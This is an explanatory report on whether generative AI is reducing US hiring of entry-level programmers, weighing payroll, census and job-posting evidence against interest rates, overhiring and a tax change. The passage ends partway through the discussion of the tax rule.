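# Generative AI and entry-level computer science careers: hiring, tasks and the skills that keep their value

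## Entry-level computing jobs and what graduates now meet

An entry-level computing job is open to people with little or no paid programming experience. The title is usually junior developer or junior software engineer, though testing, data work and IT support also have entry-level jobs. These jobs have long been the normal way into the profession for computer science graduates in the United States.

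Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, US employers have hired fewer beginners into computing jobs, while employment of experienced programmers has held up. Economists disagree about the cause. ChatGPT and later generative AI tools, which produce text or code on request, can do a good part of the work beginners used to do. But the same years brought higher interest rates, more remote work and the end of a hiring boom. The cause matters to anyone deciding what to study, because hiring usually recovers from a slump but may not recover if the work itself has changed.

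Researchers also define "entry-level" differently. Those who study job advertisements usually mean a job open to people with about two years of experience or less. Those who use payroll or government records often cannot see a person's experience, so they use an age band instead, commonly 22 to 25. The two groups only partly overlap, because an age band leaves out a 35-year-old who has just retrained and can include a 25-year-old with four years of experience.

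### What junior programmers did, and why firms hired them

Before 2022, junior programmers spent most of their first year on small tasks. A senior colleague chose a bug with a known cause, a missing test, or a routine feature similar to existing ones. The junior wrote the code, and the senior reviewed it, often asking for changes more than once before accepting it into the product. The trade site Techstrong.it describes this arrangement as producing volume under supervision. Juniors did much of their learning during review, when they found out why code that ran correctly was still wrong for that system.

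A beginner of this kind drew a salary, took up some of a senior developer's week, and could easily slow the team down for the first few months. Firms hired beginners anyway because the routine work needed doing, a junior did it for less than a senior would, and experienced people were scarce. During the boom, computing students were getting job offers without applying, according to the Associated Press report *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). A junior who stayed also became, in a few years, a mid-level developer who already knew the firm's code.

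That last reason applies to the whole industry as well as to a single firm. Axios quotes economists at Warwick, the London School of Economics and Oxford's Ellison Institute who call beginners the "pipeline of future experienced workers". Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, told Hollingsworth and Forster that if hiring does not change, firms are "not going to have mid-level career people in a few years".

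The bargain depended on enough routine work to cover the cost of training juniors, and on senior staff in a position to teach them. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York argue that remote work has damaged this teaching. Generative AI affects the routine work first.

### Terms for what AI does to a job

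A coding assistant suggests or explains code while a person programs. With GitHub Copilot, for example, which went on general sale in June 2022, the programmer starts a function, the tool proposes the rest, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps with little supervision. Given a description of a bug, it searches the code for the cause, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, and a person looks at the result. Agents came into wide use only in 2025, so earlier data mostly reflect assistants.

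Economists distinguish automating uses of AI, in which it does a task in place of a person, from complementary uses, in which it helps a person do the task. The same product can be used both ways, and a single use can fall into either category depending on whose job is considered. A senior developer who has an AI assistant draft twenty tests is getting help with her own work. If she would once have given those tests to a junior developer, the junior has lost a task, even if nobody at the firm decided to automate anything.

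AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks current AI can do or speed up. Researchers typically calculate it by assessing each task on a list for that occupation. Software development scores near the top. The score doesn't measure whether a firm actually uses AI, so developers at a bank that forbids the tools have the same exposure as developers at a start-up where agents write most of the code. Some economists extend the score to industries or college majors.

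The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research organisation, used the score in *Class of 2026*. Its analysts found that young college graduates are considerably more likely than young workers without degrees to be in exposed occupations. Unemployment had risen for both groups, and the analysts took this as a sign that AI was probably not the cause. Their reasoning depends on the accuracy of the score, and it covers all young graduates, of whom programmers are a small part.

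### Unemployment by major

Most news stories on the subject take their figures from *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, a set of charts from the New York Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank. It defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 who have at least a bachelor's degree and are not enrolled in school. The unemployment rate is the share of those working or looking for work who have no job. The underemployment rate is the share of graduates in jobs that typically do not require a degree. The New York Fed (2026) counts a job as a college job if at least half of the people doing it say that a bachelor's degree is necessary.

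Unemployment among graduates of all subjects fell to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, while underemployment edged up to 42.5%, the news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The unemployment rate was 3.6% in March 2019, before the pandemic, according to a New York Fed advisory (2026).

None of this is about computing in particular. The breakdown by major comes out once a year, from a different source, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The newest edition dates from February 2026 and uses answers from 2024, and the next should appear early in 2027. The much-quoted rate for computer science therefore describes a job market two years old, from before coding agents spread. Techstrong.it set out the main rows:

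| Major | Median pay early in career | Unemployment rate | Underemployment rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All majors | $58,000 | 4.2% | 39.4% |
| Computer engineering | $90,000 | 7.8% | 15.8% |
| Computer science | $87,000 | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Philosophy | $52,000 | 5.1% | 47.1% |

Ngo (2026) reported in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate* that computer science had the fifth-highest unemployment rate of the 73 majors compared, and computer engineering the second-highest, after anthropology. In the 2023 data, the rates had been 6.1% for computer science and 7.5% for computer engineering.

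Computer science graduates are more likely than philosophy graduates to hold a job that calls for a degree, even though their unemployment rate is higher. A number of headlines have used the unemployment rate alone to present philosophy as the safer degree. If underemployment is taken as a share of the graduates who have work, about 75 of every 100 computer science graduates in the labour force held a job that called for a degree, against 58 for all majors and 50 for philosophy. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, suggested that many computing graduates can see that technology jobs pay more than most others and are willing to wait for one. Waiting would affect both rates, because a graduate who holds out for six months counts as unemployed the whole time, while one who takes a café job in the first week counts as underemployed.

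In September 2026, Hollingsworth and Forster of the Associated Press put unemployment at around 7.1% for recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering together, and blamed it partly on the number of such graduates tripling in a decade. Their figure likely comes from the same survey as the separate rates of 7.0% for computer science and 7.8% for computer engineering, so it probably isn't independent evidence. Their count of graduates is for 2024, and a weighted average of the two rates is about 7.1%, because computer science is much the larger group.

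The American Community Survey is large, but few people in it are aged 22 to 27 and hold any one particular degree, so its unemployment rates for individual majors are imprecise. The best-known criticism of these rates is *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*, by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, which looked at the 2023 data. For the 7.5% rate among computer engineers, EIG calculated a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates compatible with the sample) of 4% to 11%. A rate of 4% would indicate a boom like that of 2019, and 11% would match the worst of the Great Recession. For physics majors the interval was 2% to 12%.

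EIG also objected that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so it can look low even when the job market is bad. It preferred the employment-to-population ratio, the share of a group that has a job. For computer and information sciences graduates aged 22 to 27, that share was 90% in 2023, a little over one percentage point lower than in 2022 but higher than in any year of the decade before the pandemic.

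The objection about sample size still holds for the 2024 edition. The rise from 7.5% to 7.8% among computer engineers is well within the margin of error, and many of the differences in the ranking very likely are too. But computer science is a much bigger major, so its margin of error should be smaller. When EIG pooled six computing majors to get a larger sample, unemployment rose from just under 4% in 2022 to just under 6% in 2023. That rise is hard to put down to chance, and the 2024 figure for computer science is higher again. EIG's verdict that the collapse was "greatly exaggerated, at least for now" was a fair reading of 2023 but fits the later data less well.

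In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that counting people who have stopped looking for work but say they want a job adds nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate of recent graduates of all majors. Even so, they found no statistically significant rise in the rate in the summer of 2026.

Employers' records avoid the problem of small samples. Gioino (2026), in the Fortune article *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*, describes a Census Bureau paper that uses such records to follow graduates of the 10% of majors most exposed to AI. After ChatGPT's release, these graduates' chances of having a job one quarter after leaving college fell by five percentage points, and their earnings in the first full quarter of work fell by 13%. About half of the lost earnings came from lower pay within the same industries. The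 rest came from graduates going into other industries, mainly low-paying ones such as restaurants and retail.

That does not obviously fit with a computer science underemployment rate of only 19.1%. Timing must be part of the explanation. The New York Fed's figure covers ages 22 to 27, so the 2024 average still includes people who found work during the 2021 boom, while the Census economists look at each class as it leaves college. The Census group also includes majors other than computer science. Records of this type generally identify the employer's industry rather than the job, so a graduate who maintains a supermarket chain's ordering system counts as working in retail. Gioino pictures computer science graduates ringing up groceries, which surely happens, but both cases look the same in the records.

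### What employers advertise

The other main source is job postings. In December 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and Girls Who Code, a nonprofit that runs computing programmes for girls, released a joint study based on tens of millions of them. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut*, the study found that the share of software-developer postings open to people with two years of experience or less fell from 19.3% to 14.1% between early 2022 and early 2026. The share asking for ten years or more rose from 10.7% to 15.9%. Girls Who Code has an interest in more people studying computing, which is a reason for some care with its advice, though these figures would, if anything, discourage people from studying it.

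Both changes were 5.2 points, so the share of postings in between stayed at 70%. Firms probably raised requirements at every level rather than replacing beginners with veterans. Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found a similar pattern in a database of nearly all US online vacancies. Junior developer vacancies fell by 14 to 15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT came out, and most of the rise in required experience came from employers asking for more under the same job titles. Fortune (2026) calls this "experience creep" and reports that it is particularly acute in tech, where weak hiring gives employers more bargaining power.

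The share of developer jobs open to beginners can fall while the number of those jobs rises. If employers post 1,000 developer jobs one year, 15% of them for beginners, and 1,150 the next, 14% of them for beginners, then beginner openings rise from 150 to 161. Something like this could happen in the current recovery. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported a 15% rise in US software listings, led by senior and AI-related roles.

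The number of beginner postings also fell over the full four years. Their share went from 19.3% to 14.1%, so employers would have had to advertise 37% more developer jobs overall to keep the number level, and they advertised fewer. Hollingsworth and Forster note that software postings on the jobs site Indeed peaked in early 2022 and are now far below that. Lichtenberg reports that the number of entry-level developer postings has dropped nearly 30% since ChatGPT's launch. Fortune's summary of the same article says postings for beginners fell 27% in four years, but this looks like the kind of slip described above, since 27% is the fall in their share. Early 2022 was also the top of a boom, so almost any series that begins there falls.

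Job postings also don't measure hiring directly. Firms fill many junior jobs through internships and campus recruiting, where they may hire dozens of people through one advertisement or none. Some postings never lead to a hire, and an employer who asks for three years of experience may well take someone with one. Postings are useful for tracking changes in what employers say they want, but they are a poor guide to how many beginners got jobs. Payroll records are better for that, and they too point to fewer young people in software jobs.

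Advertised pay rose over the four years, which a simple collapse in demand would not predict. The median for senior developers went from $137,000 to $173,000, up 26%. For beginners it rose from about $95,000 to a peak of around $118,000 in late 2025, then slipped to $114,000. That is still up 20%, though inflation will have offset most of the gain if these are current dollars. Perhaps the beginners' jobs that survived are the more demanding ones, at firms that pay well. Few graduates should expect $114,000, however. The median computer science graduate in the New York Fed's table earned $87,000 in 2024, and Ngo cites a projection by the National Association of Colleges and Employers of about $81,500 for the class of 2026.

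Good figures on computing graduates in other countries are scarce. Hirebase, a company that sells job-market data, measured the share of postings with an entry-level title, across all fields, that required at least three years of experience. The share was 42.2% in India, 24.2% in the UK, 17.6% in Canada, 12.7% in Germany and 11.8% in the United States. If these figures are even roughly right, American beginners face this requirement least often. But the sample is the company's own, and the differences may reflect how recruiters in each country use the words "entry-level" as much as whom they hire.

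### The search itself

Jack Zemke, a computer science student at Tulane University in New Orleans, sent out hundreds of applications and mostly heard nothing. He told Hollingsworth and Forster that, days before his graduation, he was showing a group project, an AI-powered search tool, at an engineering conference when an employee of a civil engineering firm approached him. The firm wanted somebody to be "essentially an evangelist" for AI. He spent a year there and then moved to an AI start-up.

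Colleges told the two reporters that most of their graduates eventually find work, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help working out what to do with AI. A forestry company, for example, called Georgia Tech's College of Computing. Unlike in the old junior post, a graduate in such a job may have no senior developer at the company to review their work. Technology firms that still have senior developers expect more of new hires from the start. Nicholas Mattei, who teaches computer science at Tulane, said companies now ask for graduates who can go straight into something like middle management, which he called "kind of crazy".

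Graduates from abroad have a harder time finding work. Most need an employer to sponsor an H-1B work visa to stay, and Samir Khuller, who chairs computer science at Northwestern University, pointed out that the small firms now hiring often have no staff who know how to handle the visas. Collins Kibet, a Kenyan graduate of Southern New Hampshire University, sent hundreds of applications and got a handful of interviews, mostly with AI bots. When he did reach a person, the tone changed once the visa came up. He has since started his own software company.

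## The view that AI is closing the way into the profession

The strongest evidence that AI is displacing beginners comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed millions of US workers month by month, with data to June 2026. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it has grown for people in their late thirties and forties in those occupations and for young people in less exposed ones. If AI is going to reduce employment more widely, the effect may appear first among beginners in exposed jobs.

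Many who hold this view conclude that firms have stopped hiring beginners because AI now does the work that used to justify hiring them. The Stanford economists think this is plausible but don't claim to have proved it. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), calls the findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI". A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), where Brynjolfsson is a senior fellow, is about as cautious. It attributes the hard market for young workers to AI only "partly", and says only that this "may be" so.

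### How the Stanford study works

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used only the firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Because the firms stay the same, changes in employment come from those firms hiring or losing people, not from ADP gaining or losing clients. However, the sample leaves out every firm founded since 2021 and every firm that has closed, and it has very few firms with fewer than ten employees. It therefore misses graduates who join start-ups, and colleges say more of their computing graduates now go to smaller businesses.

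ADP also supports the Stanford lab financially and can review papers before release, though only to protect confidential information.

The researchers assigned each worker an occupation using ADP's system, which sorts more than 7,000 job titles into standard occupations. About 30% of the records have no title, so the researchers filled the gaps from the same person's other months where they could and dropped the rest. They then scored each occupation's exposure to AI on a scale by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in which a task scores 1 if a language model alone could let a person do it in half the time, 0.5 if that would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. They ranked the occupations by score and divided them into fifths.

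Each fifth has the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies widely. In a similar sample that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses for its monthly updates, the most exposed fifth had 38% of the workers in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6%. The least exposed fifth includes warehouse labourers, cleaners and plumbers, and the middle fifth includes nurses, teachers and lorry drivers. The second most exposed fifth is mostly managers and professionals such as lawyers and graphic designers. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth, along with accountants, receptionists and customer service staff. So a comparison of the top two fifths with the other three roughly sets office work against all other work.

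Finally, the researchers split each fifth into six age bands and used older workers as a check. If demand for software or accounting had simply dropped, employment in those occupations should have fallen for 45-year-olds too.

Government surveys are too small to track young workers in a single occupation reliably. The main monthly one, the Current Population Survey, reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month, so its estimates for them fluctuate by 20% or more.

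### The six facts

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that total employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%. These increases rule out the idea that AI has already caused mass job losses. But people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment would have little effect on the total.

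The second fact is the 19% gap that most news stories quote. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 1,000 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 890 at the end. Had their number grown at the same rate as in less exposed jobs, there would have been 1,100, and 890 is 19% less than 1,100.

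Young office employment fell 11%, and growth in other jobs accounts for nearly half of the 19% gap. The gap measures AI's effect only if, without AI, young office employment would have grown as fast as young employment in warehouses, hospitals and schools, and nobody can observe whether it would have.

There is no comparable gap for older workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10%, much like employment in the rest of the economy. Across all occupations, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. Employment in every older age group grew over the same period.

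Among young workers, the gap appears mainly in the two most exposed fifths. Growth in the second and third fifths was about the same as in the least exposed fifth, but it was about 15 percentage points lower in the fourth fifth and 18 points lower in the most exposed. Perhaps AI affects hiring only once it can do a large enough share of a job. But the same pattern would appear if something other than AI had hurt young office workers in particular.

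Third, the gap keeps growing. By the same calculation, it was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. The first version of the paper reported a relative decline of 13%, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised to 16% in November 2025. Those two estimates came from a statistical model that compared young workers within the same firm, so that trouble at a particular firm could not drive the result. Because the 19% figure was calculated differently, the three numbers do not form a series.

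The within-firm model has held up less well than the simple comparison. In the August 2025 version, it gave a decline of nearly 12% for the most exposed fifth. With the same rules for choosing firms, the new data give a decline of about 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A looser rule that includes more small firms gives a statistically significant decline of about 7%. For the second most exposed fifth, the estimated decline is roughly 10% to 13% under either rule. Part of the change comes from better matching of job titles to occupations, so the older number was probably too high. The raw gap is larger than any estimate the within-firm model now gives, and a single figure for the decline inside the average firm would be nearer 10% than 19%.

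The fourth fact is that the decline came through hiring. The researchers measured both hiring and departures as a share of the group's size a year earlier. Since 2022 workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their jobs, and among the young, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth as in the least exposed. The two groups differed in how many people firms hired. Firms have not been dismissing the juniors they already had at a higher rate, at least in this sample, so the loss falls on people who have not yet been hired. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study, by Hyman and colleagues, that found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

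Any slowdown in hiring shrinks the 22 to 25 age group faster than older ones, because workers age out of it within four years and firms have to keep refilling it. The researchers answer that firms cut hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs by more than the group's normal turnover can explain. They also find the gap in occupations that few graduates enter and among workers aged 18 to 21.

The fifth fact is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. This is the main evidence for the paper's preferred explanation.

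The sixth is that firms have adjusted through jobs rather than pay. Base salaries moved in much the same way across exposure fifths and age groups, and young people's starting pay had no clear relation to exposure. ADP's figures leave out bonuses and stock, which matter a good deal in technology firms. Falling demand would normally push wages down, but employers are slow to cut pay, and AI may raise the value of the tasks that remain. Young software developers are a small exception, since for a while their base pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers. One reading is that firms stopped hiring the lower-paid beginners and kept the higher-paid ones, which would fit with the rise in advertised pay for beginners since 2022.

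### Software developers

The paper's appendix charts developers' employment by age group, with November 2022 set to 1, but doesn't give the underlying numbers. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described the updated chart as showing large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for the rest. Employment of customer service representatives follows a similar pattern. Among home health aides, whose work AI hardly affects, employment has grown most in the youngest group.

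According to the website AI Directory, ADP data show that employment of early-career developers in July 2025 was about 20% below its late 2022 peak. The figure is best treated as approximate, because the site is minor and the data predate the better matching of job titles. Employment of all 22 to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 12% below its November 2022 level in June 2026. Developers seem to have lost more than the average exposed occupation, though measuring from a peak always makes a fall look a little bigger.

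These series are more relevant to a computing graduate than the 19% figure, which covers trainee accountants and receptionists as well as programmers. That figure hardly changes when the researchers leave out all computer occupations. This supports the AI explanation, because the end of the technology industry's hiring boom should not affect receptionists. It also means that much of the evidence for why the jobs disappeared comes from occupations quite unlike programming.

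### Codified and tacit knowledge

The explanation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour depends on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is written down and taught in courses and manuals, such as the syntax of a programming language or the steps for writing a test. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and from working with others, and is hard to write down. A developer with ten years at a payments company may know which parts of the system break at the end of the month and which customer requests will cause trouble later, but probably couldn't list them all.

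Language models learn mostly from text, so they should be strongest in knowledge that people have already written down, which is also most of what a new graduate has to offer. If a model does the routine work that used to cover the cost of training a junior, the firm loses its immediate reason to hire one. Senior developers have the experience to judge the model's output, so AI makes them more productive. On this account, AI reduces demand for beginners and supports demand for senior developers.

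Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard the automation measure as their most direct evidence for this. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes data on what people use Claude for, based on millions of conversations. Its researchers label each conversation as automating, such as telling Claude to format a document, or complementary, such as asking it to explain a concept or check one's own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a single calculation to compare employment growth with both measures and with how much people in each occupation's line of work use Claude.

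The table shows the result for an occupation one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above the average on each measure. The numbers are differences in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points. The later data combine three releases from September 2025 to April 2026.

| Age | Automating use (March 2025 data) | Automating use (later data) | Complementary use (March 2025 data) |
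| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22–25 | −9.8 | −8.4 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | −4.1 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 |

Among the youngest workers, greater use of AI to automate tasks is associated with employment growth about 10 points lower (a coefficient of about −0.10 in the paper's units). This association weakens with age and is close to zero by the time workers reach their forties. Greater use of AI to complement workers is associated with slightly faster employment growth for those over 40. For young workers, that association is too weak to distinguish from zero and turns slightly negative in the later data, so there is no sign here that working alongside AI has protected beginners.

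Of everything in the paper, I-would-expect-otherwise results like this age pattern are the hardest for a rival explanation to reproduce.

Higher interest rates or remote work could hurt beginners, but neither would obviously hurt them most in the occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude.

The labels describe how a person talks to Claude, though, and are weak evidence of whether a job has gone. A student who pastes in an error message from a Python script, tries the fix and comes back with the next error counts as automating, although the student is still doing the programming. The data also come only from users of one company's product.

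The researchers tested the knowledge explanation separately by rating how much codified and tacit knowledge each occupation needs. They describe the ratings in two ways. In the main text, the ratings are based on the education and experience an occupation requires and on official descriptions of the work. In the appendix, which has the results, a language model (OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini) read 7,514 job descriptions and scored each from 1 to 10, once for codified and once for tacit knowledge. The researchers then averaged the scores for each occupation and classified it as high or low in each type of knowledge.

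Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew more slowly in occupations high in codified knowledge. Among older workers, it grew faster in occupations high in tacit knowledge. Both results fit the explanation, but the evidence for beginners is weaker. Once the researchers account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the link between codified knowledge and slower growth among young workers is no longer statistically significant. The link between tacit knowledge and faster growth among older workers remains significant.

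The ratings have another weakness for programming. The instructions to the model list programming as a codified skill, learned from documentation, and complex problem solving and judgement as tacit skills, so a high codified score for developers is partly an assumption. Each occupation also has a single score, which is the same for a new graduate and a 50-year-old colleague. The study did not measure what graduates or their seniors know. The authors call the exercise suggestive, which seems right.

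Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped the states by how much their residents use Claude relative to the size of the workforce. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states with the most use, and it fell least in the states with the least use. By region, the fall was 21% in the West and 7% in the South. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but heavy users of Claude probably cluster in states with large technology industries, which had the biggest hiring boom to recover from. ADP hides firms' identities, so the researchers could not tell from its payroll data whether a particular employer that stopped hiring juniors had begun to use AI.

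### Government records

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds a similar decline in different data. Tucker used records that link employers to their employees, which cover far more of the economy than one payroll company's clients. The records don't list occupations, so Tucker compared industries within each state by their AI exposure, for workers aged 22 to 24. In the most exposed fifth of these state-industry groups, employment of young workers, adjusted for other factors, fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it was stable in less exposed industries. Fewer hires explain most of the fall, as in the Stanford study, and the pattern appears in most sectors.

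The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate is hires divided by the number already employed, and that number had shrunk. An industry that employs 1,000 young workers and hires 400 a year has a hiring rate of 40%. If it later employs 880 and hires 352 a year, the rate is still 40%, but it hires 48 fewer people.

Industry data are less precise than occupation data, since they count a software company's receptionist the same as its developers. Still, the agreement between the two sets of records is the best reason to think that the fall is real and not peculiar to ADP's clients. Its cause is less certain, as Tucker finds that some shifts in trend began around the start of the pandemic and estimates that interest-rate changes may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

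The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause. Tucker finds that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few employers can have reorganised work around it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the fullest set of controls, the payroll declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and it thinks other factors probably caused the earlier ones. A decline that starts in 2024 is easier to attribute to AI than one that starts within weeks of ChatGPT's release, unless firms froze hiring in anticipation of what the tools would do.

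### Anthropic's own study

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) report a more modest result in *Labor market impacts of AI*. Both are economists at Anthropic, which sells coding tools and so has an interest in the subject. It is hard to say which result would serve that interest, because finding no harm would reassure critics, while finding large effects would advertise the product.

Under a measure called observed exposure, a task counts only if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. Use that assists a worker gets half the weight of use that automates the task. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but actual use covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest score of any occupation, at 75%. Official statistics count programmers, who mostly write code to a specification, separately from software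 developers.

Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure. They found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among exposed workers as a whole or among young ones. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it may have missed a smaller effect. The comparison also leaves out new graduates who can't find a first programming job, because the survey records an unemployed person's last occupation and people who have never had a job don't have one.

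For that reason they also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The share starting jobs in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month, while the share starting jobs in the most exposed ones fell by about half a percentage point, with the two rates diverging in 2024. On average since ChatGPT's release, the rate of starting exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant. There was no such fall among workers over 25. TechInformed reported that the chart of these rates was first published with its labels swapped and that Anthropic corrected it three days later. Economists at the Dallas Fed, another regional branch of the US central bank, used the same survey and also found that employment of young people in highly exposed jobs was falling.

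The Anthropic and Stanford studies are not fully independent, because both use Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. But their employment figures come from separate surveys and payrolls, and both studies find the change in the hiring of people under 26. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that the young people missing from exposed jobs are not necessarily out of work. They may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken a different kind of job or gone back to school.

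## The view that remote work, interest rates and overhiring explain the decline

ChatGPT arrived during several other changes that were bad for young office workers. By November 2022, the US Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for eight months, technology firms were ending a hiring boom, a new tax rule had made software developers more expensive to employ, and working from home had outlasted the pandemic. These changes mostly affect office jobs, which are also the jobs with high AI exposure. A comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations therefore combines their effects with any effect of AI.

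### Timing and interest rates

Most critics of the AI explanation start with the timing of the decline. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) analysed 238 million US job postings and found that advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, as the Fed began to raise rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Higher rates make it costlier to finance investments that take years to pay off, such as developing software or hiring a new graduate. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, against less than 2% in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet are economists at Google, which has an interest in AI not being blamed, but researchers at the New York Fed also found that the relative decline in these postings began before ChatGPT.

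A hiring slowdown that begins in the spring may not show up in payrolls until winter, and it shows up first among young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If firms hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year, the 22 to 25 group shrinks by a quarter while the older groups stay level, so a freeze that applied to everyone would look as if it had targeted beginners.

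They also found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, with junior ones levelling off sooner. That seems to contradict the falling share of developer postings open to beginners. But seniority in their data is inferred from job titles and descriptions, so the data may not show when an employer starts asking for more years of experience under the same title.

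Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly counts of people claiming unemployment insurance to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad occupation group. The risk is normally much lower in office work than in jobs such as construction, but this gap shrank from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In a simple test, the risk rose sharply for AI-exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. This rise was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently from other occupations.

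Interest rates were high for most of the period after ChatGPT's release, so this method can't easily separate their effect from that of AI. Unemployment insurance claims also miss graduates who have never had a job. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk for computing workers rose after the release. Frank and colleagues accept that timing alone can't rule out AI as a cause there, and those two states are home to many of the largest technology employers.

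The researchers used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study graduates. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. Recent classes also got fewer well-paid jobs in general, which suggests that the whole graduate job market had tightened. The researchers also matched graduates to course syllabi from 2017 or earlier. Graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks that language models can do, such as writing and coding, found work slightly faster after ChatGPT's release. The effect is tiny, and students choose their own courses, but the result gives no sign that such coursework had become a handicap.

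The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) answered the interest-rate argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. AI-exposed jobs were less sensitive than average, because the most sensitive jobs include construction work. Controlling for this sensitivity hardly changes their results. However, the estimates come from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods, so they may understate what the 2022 increases did to software firms. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. Tucker estimates from government records that rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, which is a reasonable middle position.

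### The end of the boom

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. EPI calculates that employment in the information sector, which includes software publishers as well as film and telecoms, has fallen 8.5% since 2023 and is now 2.0% below its 2019 level, which implies that it grew about 7% between 2019 and 2023. The easiest way for a firm with too many staff to cut costs is to stop hiring, which hurts beginners first.

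If firms were only correcting for the boom, the decline should have stopped once young workers' employment returned to its earlier level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this using firms whose payroll records go back to 2018. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, as office work held up better in the lockdowns. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. It was back at its earlier level by about November 2022 and is now about 17 points below it.

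This is good evidence against a simple return to normal, though it doesn't show what the new cause is. The Stanford economists list remote work and disrupted schooling as candidates alongside AI. The fall averaged roughly five points a year between mid-2020 and November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and continued at about the same rate afterwards.

The gap is about as wide when computer jobs are excluded, so overhiring at technology firms can't be the whole cause, but it may well explain part of the larger decline among young developers. The Stanford economists attribute that decline to "various factors".

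### The tax change

Until 2022, a US firm could deduct its developers' salaries from its taxable income in the year it paid them. From that year, a tax provision, Section 174, required firms to spread the deduction for research costs, including software development, over five years. Suppose a start-up took in $1 million and spent all of it on developers. Under the old rule it had no taxable profit. Under the new one it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year, so it owed 21% federal tax on at least $800,000, which is at least $168,000.

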